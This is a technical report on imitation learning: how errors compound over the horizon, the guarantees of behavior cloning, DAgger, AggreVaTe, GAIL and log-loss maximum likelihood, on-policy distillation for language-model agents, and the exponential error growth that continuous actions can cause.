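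### The error rate on unfamiliar states

Using ε = 0.001 in both bounds favored DAgger. Behavior cloning's error rate is measured on ordinary driving. DAgger's also covers skids, shoulders and other situations that earlier policies reached, and a single policy has to fit all of them. If DAgger's error rate on this mix is 0.01, its bound is 5 when μ = 5, half of behavior cloning's 10, but 20 when μ = 20, twice behavior cloning's. In general, DAgger has the smaller bound only if its error rate is less than H/μ times behavior cloning's.

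The size of ε_N is also hard to predict. For this reason, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) warn in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that guarantees from online learning may not translate into equally strong statements about how much data a learner needs.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, construct a two-step problem in which ε_N is large and DAgger can keep choosing the worse of two policies. The good policy matches the demonstrator closely except in one state, which it almost never enters but the bad policy enters often. If training starts with the bad policy, that state fills the dataset, the good policy looks worse on the data, and every retraining picks the bad one again. DAgger's theorem still holds, but because ε_N is large, it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the good policy.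 Liu and colleagues propose giving a state less weight when the candidate under evaluation would rarely reach it.

### Tests in two video games

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, with a person steering as the demonstrator. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The imitator was a linear rule that computed a steering angle five times per second from a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. In each of 20 rounds, each method got one more lap of data, about 1,000 images.

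| Method | Falls per lap |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning on the person's laps | No improvement as data grew |
| SMILe | About 2 after 20 rounds |
| DAgger | Almost none after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

Adding more of the person's laps didn't improve supervised learning because the laps were all very similar. SMILe's remaining falls happened partly because it chose randomly among policies, some of which were bad.

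In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each button would do. The imitator saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions. The supervised policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no example of standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policies ran into obstacles in the early rounds, received the planner's labels there and learned to get past them. DAgger also beat SMILe and an older method called SEARN on the average distance Mario covered, at every setting tested.

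DAgger's average distance was 2,980 when the planner controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control started at 100% and halved each round. The planner's extra help probably produced this small gain because, without it, early rounds yield many near-identical images of Mario facing the same wall.

In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Using the previous guess raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess has little lasting effect in this task, which may explain why the gain is modest.

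### Learning what each action costs

DAgger counts every disagreement as one error, whether the imitator turns slightly late or drives off a cliff. Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that a policy that drives off the cliff immediately can agree with the demonstrator at nearly every step, because once the car has gone over the edge the demonstrator's label is always "go straight", which is very easy to predict. In a 100-step drive, this policy's error rate could be as low as 0.01. The μHε bound still holds, because μ is near 100 and the bound allows a loss of 100, but a learner that selects policies only by agreement may well choose this one.

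Their alternative is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). In each episode, the current policy acts until a randomly chosen step, where the learner tries an action and the demonstrator then takes over. The learner records the total reward from that step on. From many such episodes, it learns to choose, in each state, the action that leads to the highest total reward if the demonstrator then takes over. As in DAgger, the data accumulate over rounds.

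This works because each bracket in the relay sum is the value lost when the imitator chooses the action at step t and the demonstrator finishes the drive. DAgger limits that loss indirectly, bounding it by μ times the chance of disagreement. AggreVaTe trains on the loss itself, so its bound doesn't include μ. After enough rounds, the regret is at most H times the average value that the best available policy loses per step by not taking the best action.

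A bracket can also be negative. Suppose the demonstrator always brakes too hard before bends. The learner tries braking gently, hands the car back and finds the drive goes better. With enough such improvements, the imitator's value exceeds the demonstrator's. Sun and colleagues tested a neural-network version on simulated control tasks, using demonstrators that other programs had trained by reinforcement learning. The imitator beat its demonstrator by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link arm and by 13.7% at walking. At hopping on one leg, it reached 97% of the demonstrator's score. These figures are slightly too high because they are for the best policy found during training.

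AggreVaTe needs someone to score the drives, or at least to estimate a penalty for each action. Its guarantee covers only that score, whereas a small distance between whole episodes covers every reward. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate, such as a very large penalty for going off a cliff, may be better than counting disagreements.

AggreVaTe also assumes that the imitator will later drive about as well as the demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell imagine a demonstrator who takes a shortcut along a narrow road with a cliff on either side. No policy available to the imitator can stay on that road, but a longer, safe road leads to the same place. Because the demonstrator does well after turning onto the shortcut, AggreVaTe learns to turn there too, and the imitator eventually falls off.

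### Acting without asking for labels

Some methods let the imitator practice in the environment without querying the demonstrator. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and rewards the imitator for pairs classified as the demonstrator's.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) compares GAIL with behavior cloning on tasks without a fixed last step. A reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps. The paper measures imitation error by divergences, such as the KL divergence, which is the expected log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities. If the demonstrator's and the cloned policy's actions have an average KL divergence of ε on the demonstrator's states, the regret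 can grow like √ε/(1 − γ)². For GAIL, ε is a divergence between the distributions of state–action pairs that the two policies visit, and the regret grows at most like √ε/(1 − γ).

The horizon appears only once as a factor because a policy's value is the effective horizon times its average reward over the state-action pairs it visits. If two policies visit nearly the same pairs, their average rewards are nearly equal, and the horizon multiplies the difference once. Errors still compound, but this appears as a larger ε, because a policy that drifts off the road visits different states. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which method gets better results from the same recordings, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that GAIL is better overall.

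Rajaraman and colleagues add in their 2021 paper that this analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, and they note that GAIL's error shrinks like 1/√N with N demonstrations, compared with 1/N for behavior cloning. They prove that even with this knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order H^1.5/N when there are three or more states, so the algorithm from their 2020 paper has the best possible dependence on the horizon. For a 100-step drive, H^1.5 is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the H² that applies without this knowledge.

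Knowing the dynamics helps because it lets the learner plan a way back to the states the demonstrator visited. For example, a driver who knows how the car responds can return to the road without having seen anyone do it.

Knowing that the demonstrator is optimal can also help, but only when the dynamics are known. For problems with three states and a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is about 1/N regardless of the episode length H. If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, no algorithm can reliably achieve regret below order √H/N on such problems.

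### Teachers and students among language models

Supervised fine-tuning on text from a stronger model is behavior cloning, with the stronger model (the "teacher") as demonstrator and the model being trained (the "student") as imitator. In on-policy distillation, as *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, the student generates the responses and is trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities for them. This is DAgger with tokens as actions, except that the student usually trains on its latest outputs rather than on a growing dataset.

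The usual training objective is the reverse KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's over text generated by the student. It penalizes the student for generating text that is unlikely under the teacher, but penalizes it little for leaving out text that the teacher might generate. That suits a small student that can't reproduce the teacher's full range of outputs.

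Some versions use the teacher's probabilities for every next token, and others use only its probability for the token that the student generated. Liu and colleagues prove that the narrower feedback can require far more data. The teacher may assign a high probability to a token that the student never generates, and the narrower feedback doesn't include that probability.

Compounding errors may not be the main reason on-policy distillation works. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained teachers by reinforcement learning from the same base models as the students, so each student could in principle represent its teacher. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of math problems, plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations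 came from outside the student's model family, fine-tuning fell well short. Zhang and colleagues also show that interaction can help such a mismatched student even when H = 1, where errors cannot compound.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some support for the same conclusion. On tasks where the learner sees less than the demonstrator, behavior cloning's error grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks found little growth in error when the learner could represent its demonstrator. The Mario test fits this pattern, since a linear rule with a partial view had to copy a planner that saw everything.

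Agents that use software tools over many turns look more like the driving problem. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first measured the drift. They took a student trained on the expert's recordings, ran it on ten bug-fixing tasks, and compared its history with the expert's at each turn. The difference rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30, then more slowly.

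Lauffer and colleagues' remedy resembles AggreVaTe. The student starts a task, and at a random turn the expert takes over and finishes it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. After training on 961 such runs and 2,000 ordinary expert runs, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 40.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 31.2%. Training on 3,000 ordinary expert runs instead brought it to 36.0%. Training on the student's part of each run as well removed nearly all of the gain. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee isn't known to carry over to their method.

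Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher is picked less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, regardless of which one acts. The researchers tested small students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 466 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

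| Training method | Tasks solved, 4B student | Tasks solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation starts slowly here because a weak student working alone soon gets into hopeless situations, where the teacher's labels are of little use. Li and colleagues also tracked the reverse KL divergence between the 4B student and its teacher on the student's own states. Under fine-tuning on the teacher's states, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training made the match worse, raising it to about 0.126. With turn-by-turn mixing, it stayed near 0.10.

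### What the labels cost

Twenty laps of Super Tux Kart at 1,000 images each require about 20,000 steering labels. A planner or a language model can easily supply that many, but a person has to watch every lap and steer a kart that doesn't respond, without the feedback that normally guides a driver.

DAgger also requires the imitator to make mistakes during training. A game puts the kart back on the track after a fall, but a physical robot may need a person to reset it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that real attempts use up resources including time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure can damage objects or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. Robotics researchers still use DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method against compounding errors and applies a variant called HG-DAgger, in which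 a human supervisor takes control when the robot strays. Letting the demonstrator control the robot for much of early training also reduces the danger, but it yields fewer examples of the imitator's own mistakes.

A demonstrator who is reliable in familiar states may still give poor labels in unfamiliar ones. The theory treats the demonstrator as a policy that specifies an action in every state, but a real driver has no habits in unfamiliar states and has to guess. If the guesses are bad driving, μ is large and the bound is weak.

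Language-model teachers may have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their history already contains errors, and a teacher labeling a struggling student's work reads such a history. Lauffer and colleagues did not tell their expert that another model had written the earlier turns, yet students did no worse when the expert took over late. Students trained on runs with handovers between turns 16 and 30 solved 32.6% of the tasks, compared with 31% for handovers within the first six turns. However, the training data excluded runs that the expert failed to rescue.

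## How the training loss changes the dependence on horizon

The main reason to collect labels from a demonstrator, rather than learn from recordings alone, is that behavior cloning's regret can grow with the square of the horizon H. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that learning from recordings doesn't always lead to quadratic growth. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the imitator uses one policy for every step, then cloning with log loss, a standard training loss, has regret that grows at most linearly with H. If the reward range R also stays fixed as H increases, the regret need not grow with H at all.

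### Log loss scores whole episodes

The earlier bounds use a loss that counts wrong actions. Log loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that a policy gives to the action the demonstrator took. An action with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The learner picks the candidate policy with the lowest total over all recorded steps. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict the next token.

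Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Since the candidates' episode probabilities differ only through their action probabilities, the policy with the lowest total log loss makes the whole recorded episodes most probable. Choosing this policy is called maximum likelihood estimation.

To measure how close the result is to the demonstrator, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over episodes:

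D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all episodes τ. D² ranges from 0 to 2, and the total variation distance is never larger than D. In the three-episode example from the start of this report, D² is about 0.011 and D is about 0.105, compared with a total variation distance of 0.07.

Suppose the learner has n recorded episodes and a finite set Π of |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A bad candidate wins only if it makes the recordings at least as probable as the demonstrator's policy does. The chance of that is small, for the following reasons:

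1. When the demonstrator drives, the average of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is the sum of √(P(τ)Q(τ)), which equals 1 − D²/2.
2. The n episodes are independent, so the average of the product of these ratios is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2).
3. The bad candidate can win only if this product is at least 1. A nonnegative quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average, so the chance is at most exp(−nD²/2).
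4. By the union bound, the chance that any candidate at squared distance D² or more wins is at most |Π| exp(−nD²/2).

Setting the last expression equal to a small failure probability δ gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon doesn't appear because each episode counts as one observation, whatever its length.

### From distance to regret

For a deterministic demonstrator, let q be the probability that the imitator takes at least one action that the demonstrator would not have taken. Every episode with such an action has probability zero under the demonstrator, so it adds its full probability Q(τ) to D². Hence q ≤ D². As in the earlier proof for cloning, the regret is at most R · q. Putting these together gives

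J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ R · D² ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Foster and colleagues prove this bound with a larger constant. Their argument also relies on q being the same whichever policy drives, which holds because the two cars are in the same state until the policies first disagree. A per-step error rate, by contrast, can be low on the demonstrator's states and high on the imitator's.

The older analysis also had two steps. It first showed that with n demonstrations, the per-step error rate ε is of order log|Π|/n, and then that the regret is at most RHε. Each step is tight by itself, but their worst cases differ. The error rate is as high as log|Π|/n when errors cluster, so that a few episodes are wrong at every step, whereas the regret is as high as RHε when errors are spread out, with at most one per episode. A policy that errs once in each of many episodes would soon disagree with the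 demonstrations, so training would rule it out.

Foster and colleagues show that counting errors also avoids the extra factor of H, giving the same rate as log loss, if every candidate policy is deterministic and the learner finds one that matches every recorded action. They argue that log loss is more robust to imperfect training, because stopping short of the minimum by ε adds regret of order Rε, compared with RHε for error counting. But this factor of H comes from measuring the shortfall per episode for log loss and per step for error counting. A clearer advantage of log loss is that it works for demonstrators who act at random. It is also much more practical to minimize.

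### One policy for all steps, or one for each

The horizon H can still affect the bound through the number of candidate policies, |Π|. If the imitator uses a separate policy for each step, chosen from K possibilities, then |Π| is K^H and log|Π| is H log K. If it uses one policy for all steps, log|Π| need not depend on H. Foster and colleagues compare the two cases for deterministic demonstrators. "Sparse" rewards have a fixed range R, such as 1 for arriving, and "dense" rewards can be up to 1 at each step, so R can equal H.

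| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R log\|Π\| / n | HR log K / n |
| Dense rewards | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log K / n |

The bottom right entry matches the quadratic lower bound for tabular problems, which also allows a separate policy for each step. With 1,000 states, two actions and one policy shared across all steps, there are 2^1,000 candidate policies. For a 100-step drive with dense rewards, the bound above then guarantees regret of at most 5, with 95% probability, from about 28,000 demonstrations. With a separate policy for each step, there are 2^100,000 candidates, and the same guarantee takes about 2.8 million demonstrations. The specialized tabular analysis reduced this to nearly 900,000.

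A shared policy can still behave differently at different steps. A transformer, the usual network for language models, uses the same weights at every position but takes all the text so far as input. For a language model graded 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the bound therefore does not explicitly depend on the length of the answer. This weakens LeCun's argument that generating one token at a time dooms these models. Foster and colleagues expect that the compounding errors seen in practice arise because the architecture, data or optimization makes the distribution hard to learn, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

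For neural networks, however, these formulas are of little use for estimating how much data is enough. The class of networks with 5,000 32-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 110,000, so the bound can't rule out total failure without over 220,000 demonstrations. Finer ways of counting candidates help, but the theorem is useful here mainly because it relates regret to D², which may be small for reasons the count doesn't reflect.

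### Demonstrators who act at random

For a random demonstrator, the episodes in which the imitator differs may still have some probability under the demonstrator, so the argument for q ≤ D² fails. Total variation is still at most D, so the regret is at most R · D, which is of order R√(log|Π|/n). To halve this bound, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations.

Suppose the demonstrator takes the better of two roads 60% of the time, and the drive is worth 100 on that road and 0 on the other. After 100 recordings, the learner's estimate of the 60% is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which changes the imitator's value by about 5. The error is equally likely to raise or lower the value, so gains and losses cancel when regret is averaged over many possible datasets. This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could prove that average regret falls at a faster 1/n rate for random demonstrators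 in tabular problems. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the faster rate on a single dataset, even if the guarantee only has to hold with modest probability.

Randomness that doesn't affect the reward is less of a problem. Foster and colleagues define σ² by taking, at each step, the difference between the value of the action the demonstrator took and the average value of the demonstrator's actions in that state. They square these differences, add them up over the episode and average over episodes. Up to constants and a logarithm of n, the regret is at most

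√(σ² log|Π| / n) + R log|Π| / n.

A demonstrator who picks at random between two equally good actions has σ² = 0, so only the second term remains. This does not follow from Syed and Schapire's theorems. In general, σ² can be as large as R². With dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed regret then grows like H². If no single action raises or lowers the value by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to H, and so does the number of demonstrations.

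### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to learners who can query the demonstrator. For every n and H, there is a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1 on which any learner's expected regret is at least a constant times H/n.

A simple example shows why questions may not help. Suppose one drive in n is icy from start to finish, and the two candidates differ only on ice. A wrong action on ice adds 1 to the loss and has no later effect. With probability about 37%, none of the learner's n drives is icy, so it never asks about ice. It then has to guess, and if the guess is wrong, its loss is H on every icy drive. The expected regret is about 0.18H/n.

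No interactive method can therefore improve on log-loss cloning for every set of candidate policies, but some can do better for particular sets. With a separate policy for each step, the bound for a log-loss version of DAgger has μ in place of R, which can make it much smaller. With a shared policy, DAgger's bound is of order μH log|Π|/n, compared with R log|Π|/n for cloning. DAgger's bound is then smaller only if μ is less than R/H, which in the dense case means that a wrong action reduces the total reward by less than a single step's reward. These are upper bounds, so they don't establish which method does better on a given task.

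Foster and colleagues identify several benefits of interaction that their main theorem doesn't rule out:

- **Simpler policies to learn.** A demonstrator may choose among many routes in a complicated random way. Cloning has to learn that choice. DAgger can take any route and learn how to continue from there, which may be much easier. They construct a two-step problem where DAgger needs a handful of episodes, while the data needed for cloning grows without limit as the first choice gets more complex.
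- **Feedback on value.** If the demonstrator also reports how good each action is, as in AggreVaTe, an interactive learner can ignore complicated choices that make no difference. In their example, the same reports on recorded drives don't help.
- **Exploration.** There may be a state the demonstrator never visits where their answer would reveal which candidate is right. A learner that goes there on purpose can identify the demonstrator after a few episodes. DAgger has no reason to go there.
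- **Imitators that can't represent the demonstrator.** The main theorem assumes that they can.

Noisy demonstrations are another exception, since *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that cloning can then need exponentially more data as H grows. Earlier experiments in which DAgger beat cloning aren't evidence against the theorem because, as Foster and colleagues point out, they typically used other losses and didn't test the effect of the loss.

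### Experiments with longer episodes

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues recorded neural-network experts and trained imitators from random starting weights. The imitators had the same architecture as the experts, so they could represent the experts' behavior. The rewards were scaled so that the expert's average total stayed at or below 1 as the episodes got longer, which corresponds to the sparse case.

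Two of the tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game played from screen images. The horizon varied from 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, regret hardly changed as the horizon grew in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, possibly because longer episodes contain more examples of the same skill.

In a language task, a small transformer had to complete a string of brackets by closing them in the right order, scoring 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Regret increased with the number of symbols. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. In support, they show that a measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both regret and this measure rose only a little.

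These results fit the theorem but don't rule out other explanations. Regret would also stay flat after scaling in a task where mistakes are easy to correct, and the experiments didn't include DAgger for comparison. The results don't show that log loss was responsible either, because squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game. Walker2d has continuous actions, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss gives no general guarantee for deterministic demonstrators in such problems.

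A study of software agents gives a more practical example of complexity that grows with length. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) used log loss to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's command-line sessions, cutting each session off after a set number of tokens. They gave the trained model eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

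| Tokens kept per session | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 24 | 78 |
| 8,192 | 25 | 97 |
| 12,288 | 29 | 111 |
| 16,384 | 26 | 110 |

Dang and colleagues suggest that later parts of a session teach useful skills, such as recovering from errors, but that their histories also vary more and are harder to learn from a fixed number of sessions. The last two rows differ too little to show much harm from the extra tokens, but they show no gain either. Training on short sessions first, and then on only half of the long ones, raised the number of successful attempts to 122. Adding more data of the right kind may therefore matter less than choosing which long examples to learn from.

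### When the imitator can't represent the demonstrator

Realizability is a strong assumption, especially for robots, whose sensors and bodies differ from a person's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that even if a person records demonstrations by remote control on the same model of robot, wear and manufacturing differences can make exact copying impossible. More data or computing power can't remove this source of error.

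*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner trained with log loss can fail to find a policy nearly as good as the best available candidate. If a candidate gives probability zero to even one recorded action, its log loss is infinite, however well it does elsewhere. The learner can also choose a poor candidate when every probability is positive.

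Suppose it snows on 1% of 100-step drives, and the learner must choose between two policies. A fair-weather policy copies the demonstrator perfectly on clear days, but in snow it gives the demonstrator's action only a 1% chance at each step. An erratic policy gives the demonstrator's action a 96% chance at each step in any weather. The fair-weather policy has a log loss of 0 on clear days and about 460 on snowy ones, for an average of 4.6. The erratic policy averages 4.1, so a learner that minimizes log loss tends to choose it, and more data makes this choice more certain. Yet the fair-weather policy matches the demonstrator at every step in 99% of drives, and the erratic policy in only 1.7%.

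Counting wrong actions would lead us to choose the fair-weather policy here, but it can also lead to a bad choice. It would favor a policy that makes exactly one mistake in nine drives out of ten, because that policy's error rate is only 0.9%. On the cliff road, the same policy would go over the edge in 90% of drives.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, log loss can select a policy whose D² is of order H times that of the best candidate. This corresponds to a factor of √H in D, which bounds the regret. When every candidate gives the demonstrator's actions a reasonable probability, the factor for D² is not much larger than H. If the demonstrator is a language model whose probabilities are available, mixing them into the loss gives a similar guarantee without this condition.

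Another method, the ρ-estimator, reduces the factor to a constant. It compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole episodes, but limits how much any one episode can count. In the example, the snowy drives would count as roughly one bad drive in a hundred, and the method would choose the fair-weather policy. The recordings therefore contain the information needed to choose well. But the method must search over pairs of candidates, which is impractical for a neural network.

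Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits a separate policy at each step in sequence can always avoid a factor of order H. This includes some interactive methods, such as forward training. In their construction, though, the best candidate's D² is only 2^(−H), so the theorem doesn't cover cases where that candidate has a substantial error. They also show that, for a simple class of language models, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor if a standard problem in cryptography is hard, though a factor such as √H remains possible.

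Aiming for the demonstrator's behavior may also be a mistake. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there. Practicing the second half is wasted effort, so the robot would do better to learn from states it can reach. The researchers recommend adding data from other sources, including worse demonstrations, if it covers the states that a good achievable policy would visit.

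### Learning what matters instead of the whole policy

Cloning aims to reproduce everything the demonstrator does, which can be much harder than doing equally well. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), Joshi, Li and colleagues consider questions with many correct answers. If a question has 20 correct answers, a demonstrator might use any of over a million subsets of them. The learner doesn't need to model this choice if any correct answer will do.

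Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a limited set of candidate rules for what counts as correct, rather than a limited set of candidate demonstrators. They show that maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. If the demonstrator is always correct, another learner succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. This guarantee is narrower in that it covers only rules in the candidate set. Their analysis treats an entire answer as one action, so it doesn't address how errors compound across steps.

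Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, extend the idea to many steps. Their learner needs to represent only the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the demonstrator takes over afterward. This function can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. The learner doesn't observe the reward, but it can query the demonstrator for actions in the states it reaches.

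The method, called OVI, splits the regret into the value lost at each step, as the DAgger proof does. The learner doesn't have access to the true value function, so at each step it looks for a policy that loses little value under every candidate value function. It trains these policies in step order, as in forward training.

Viano and colleagues prove that interaction is necessary for this gain. Without stronger assumptions, a learner that has only recordings needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy grows. In their experiments on control tasks, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its advantage was largest when the imitator's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

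The theorem is far from a practical estimate of how many questions are needed. The number it allows for grows like H⁵R⁴/ε⁴, where ε here is the target regret. For a 100-step drive with a reward of 1 for arriving and a target regret of 0.05, that is over 10^15 questions before logarithmic factors, while the experiments used ten rounds.

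## Why continuous actions can make errors grow exponentially

The bounds so far depend on the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's. That probability is a useful measure of error when actions are discrete, such as pressing buttons or choosing words. But a steering angle is a real number, so the imitator's angle will differ at least slightly from the demonstrator's at almost every step. If the demonstrator turns the wheel 2 degrees and the imitator turns it 2.001, the actions count as different, even though a passenger wouldn't notice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such tiny errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the system and the demonstrator both seem harmless.

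### When no action is exactly right

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator's action is an unknown function of it that never changes faster than the state does. By interpolating between n exact examples, the learner can get its typical error down to about 1/n. Yet Simchowitz and colleagues show that its worst-case chance of choosing an action that differs from the demonstrator's stays at 1, however large n is. With ε = 1, the bound H²ε doesn't rule out the imitator losing all the reward. Log loss doesn't help, because its guarantee relies on the Hellinger distance, which is at its maximum when two deterministic policies never choose exactly the same action.

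We therefore have to measure error as a distance between actions. In the proof for discrete actions, we followed two cars until their actions first differed. With real-valued actions, the cars separate by a tiny amount at once, and the loss depends on whether the gap then grows.

### Gaps that grow and gaps that shrink

Let d be the imitator's deviation from the demonstrator's path. Suppose each step multiplies d by 1.1 and the imitator's action error adds 0.001. Starting from zero, the deviation after t steps is 0.01 · (1.1^t − 1). If each step multiplies d by 0.9 instead, the deviation after t steps is 0.01 · (1 − 0.9^t).

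| Steps | Deviation with factor 1.1 | Deviation with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.0065 |
| 50 | 1.16 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 138 | 0.0100 |

With a factor of 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01. With a factor of 1.1, a car that has 1 unit of room on either side leaves its lane at step 49. Making the steering ten times more accurate only delays this to step 73. The lost reward stops growing once it reaches R, but by then the drive has already failed.

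The factor depends on the car and on how the driver reacts to a deviation, since overcorrecting enlarges a gap that a gentle correction would shrink. Two drivers can steer almost identically on the usual path but react quite differently just beside it, so the demonstrator's factor may be 0.9 and the imitator's 1.1.

### The exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues chose assumptions that make the task look easy. The system and the demonstrator are both deterministic and respond smoothly to changes in the state. The system is also strongly stable, meaning that the effect of any small push fades by a constant factor per step, as in the right-hand column above. This holds both when the system runs on a preset sequence of actions (open-loop stability) and when the demonstrator reacts to it (closed-loop stability).

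They construct a family of such problems in which n demonstrations are enough to reduce the action error on the demonstrator's states to a small ε_n. But for any learner in a broad class, the family includes a problem on which its expected loss is at least on the order of 1.05^H · ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling. Since 1.05^100 is about 131, if ε_n falls like 1/n, making the drive 100 steps longer takes about 131 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound the same.

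The theorem covers imitators that choose an action from the current state alone, whose average action varies smoothly with the state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Any learner that produces such a policy without interacting with the system fails, whether it uses behavior cloning, infers a reward from the recordings, or even optimizes a known reward. For a wider class of random imitators, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the loss may no longer grow exponentially but still shrinks more slowly with extra data than the training error does.

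When the system is stable only under the demonstrator's control, the lower bound worsens to order 2^H · ε_n and applies to every imitator, including ones with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions.

### How accurate copying can destabilize a stable system

The proof centers on two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. The state has two coordinates, x and y. Near the usual path, the demonstrators keep x at exactly zero, so their recordings show how to react to y but not to x. The recordings look the same in both worlds.

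Let a be the strength of the imitator's reaction to x. In one version of the construction, an imitator that copies the recorded reactions to y multiplies any deviation in x by 1.5 + a per step in one world and by a − 0.875 in the other. The demonstrators use a = −1.5 in the first world and a = 0.875 in the second, which removes the deviation in one step. The imitator has no information about which world it is in, and because the two factors differ by 2.375, no single a can bring both between −1 and 1. The best compromise makes both factors about 1.19 in size, which multiplies a small deviation by more than 5,000 in 50 steps.

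Both worlds are stable without any action, so an imitator that did nothing would be safe. In the first world, that stability depends on y's effect on x. The demonstrator's recorded reactions cancel this effect, so an imitator that copies them accurately cancels it too, but it does not know the reaction to x that is then needed to keep the world stable.

The initial slip comes from drives that start in a different region, where the correct action is too complicated a function to learn exactly from n examples. More demonstrations make the slip smaller but never reveal a. A learner that knew the dynamics could rule out the reactions that destabilize the system, although the search might take too long to be practical.

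If the imitator keeps the system stable and rewards change gradually with state and action, the imitator's loss is at most a fixed multiple of its total action error on the demonstrator's states. The multiple is 30 if deviations shrink by 10% per step and the imitator's action never changes faster than the state. The same training error can therefore lead to a modest loss or an exponentially large one, depending on whether the imitator keeps the system stable.

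Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network in a simulation of the construction. During training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it deviated more from the demonstrator when it was run. Over long runs, random actions beat every learned policy because the effects of the random actions kept fading.

### Imitators that escape the bound

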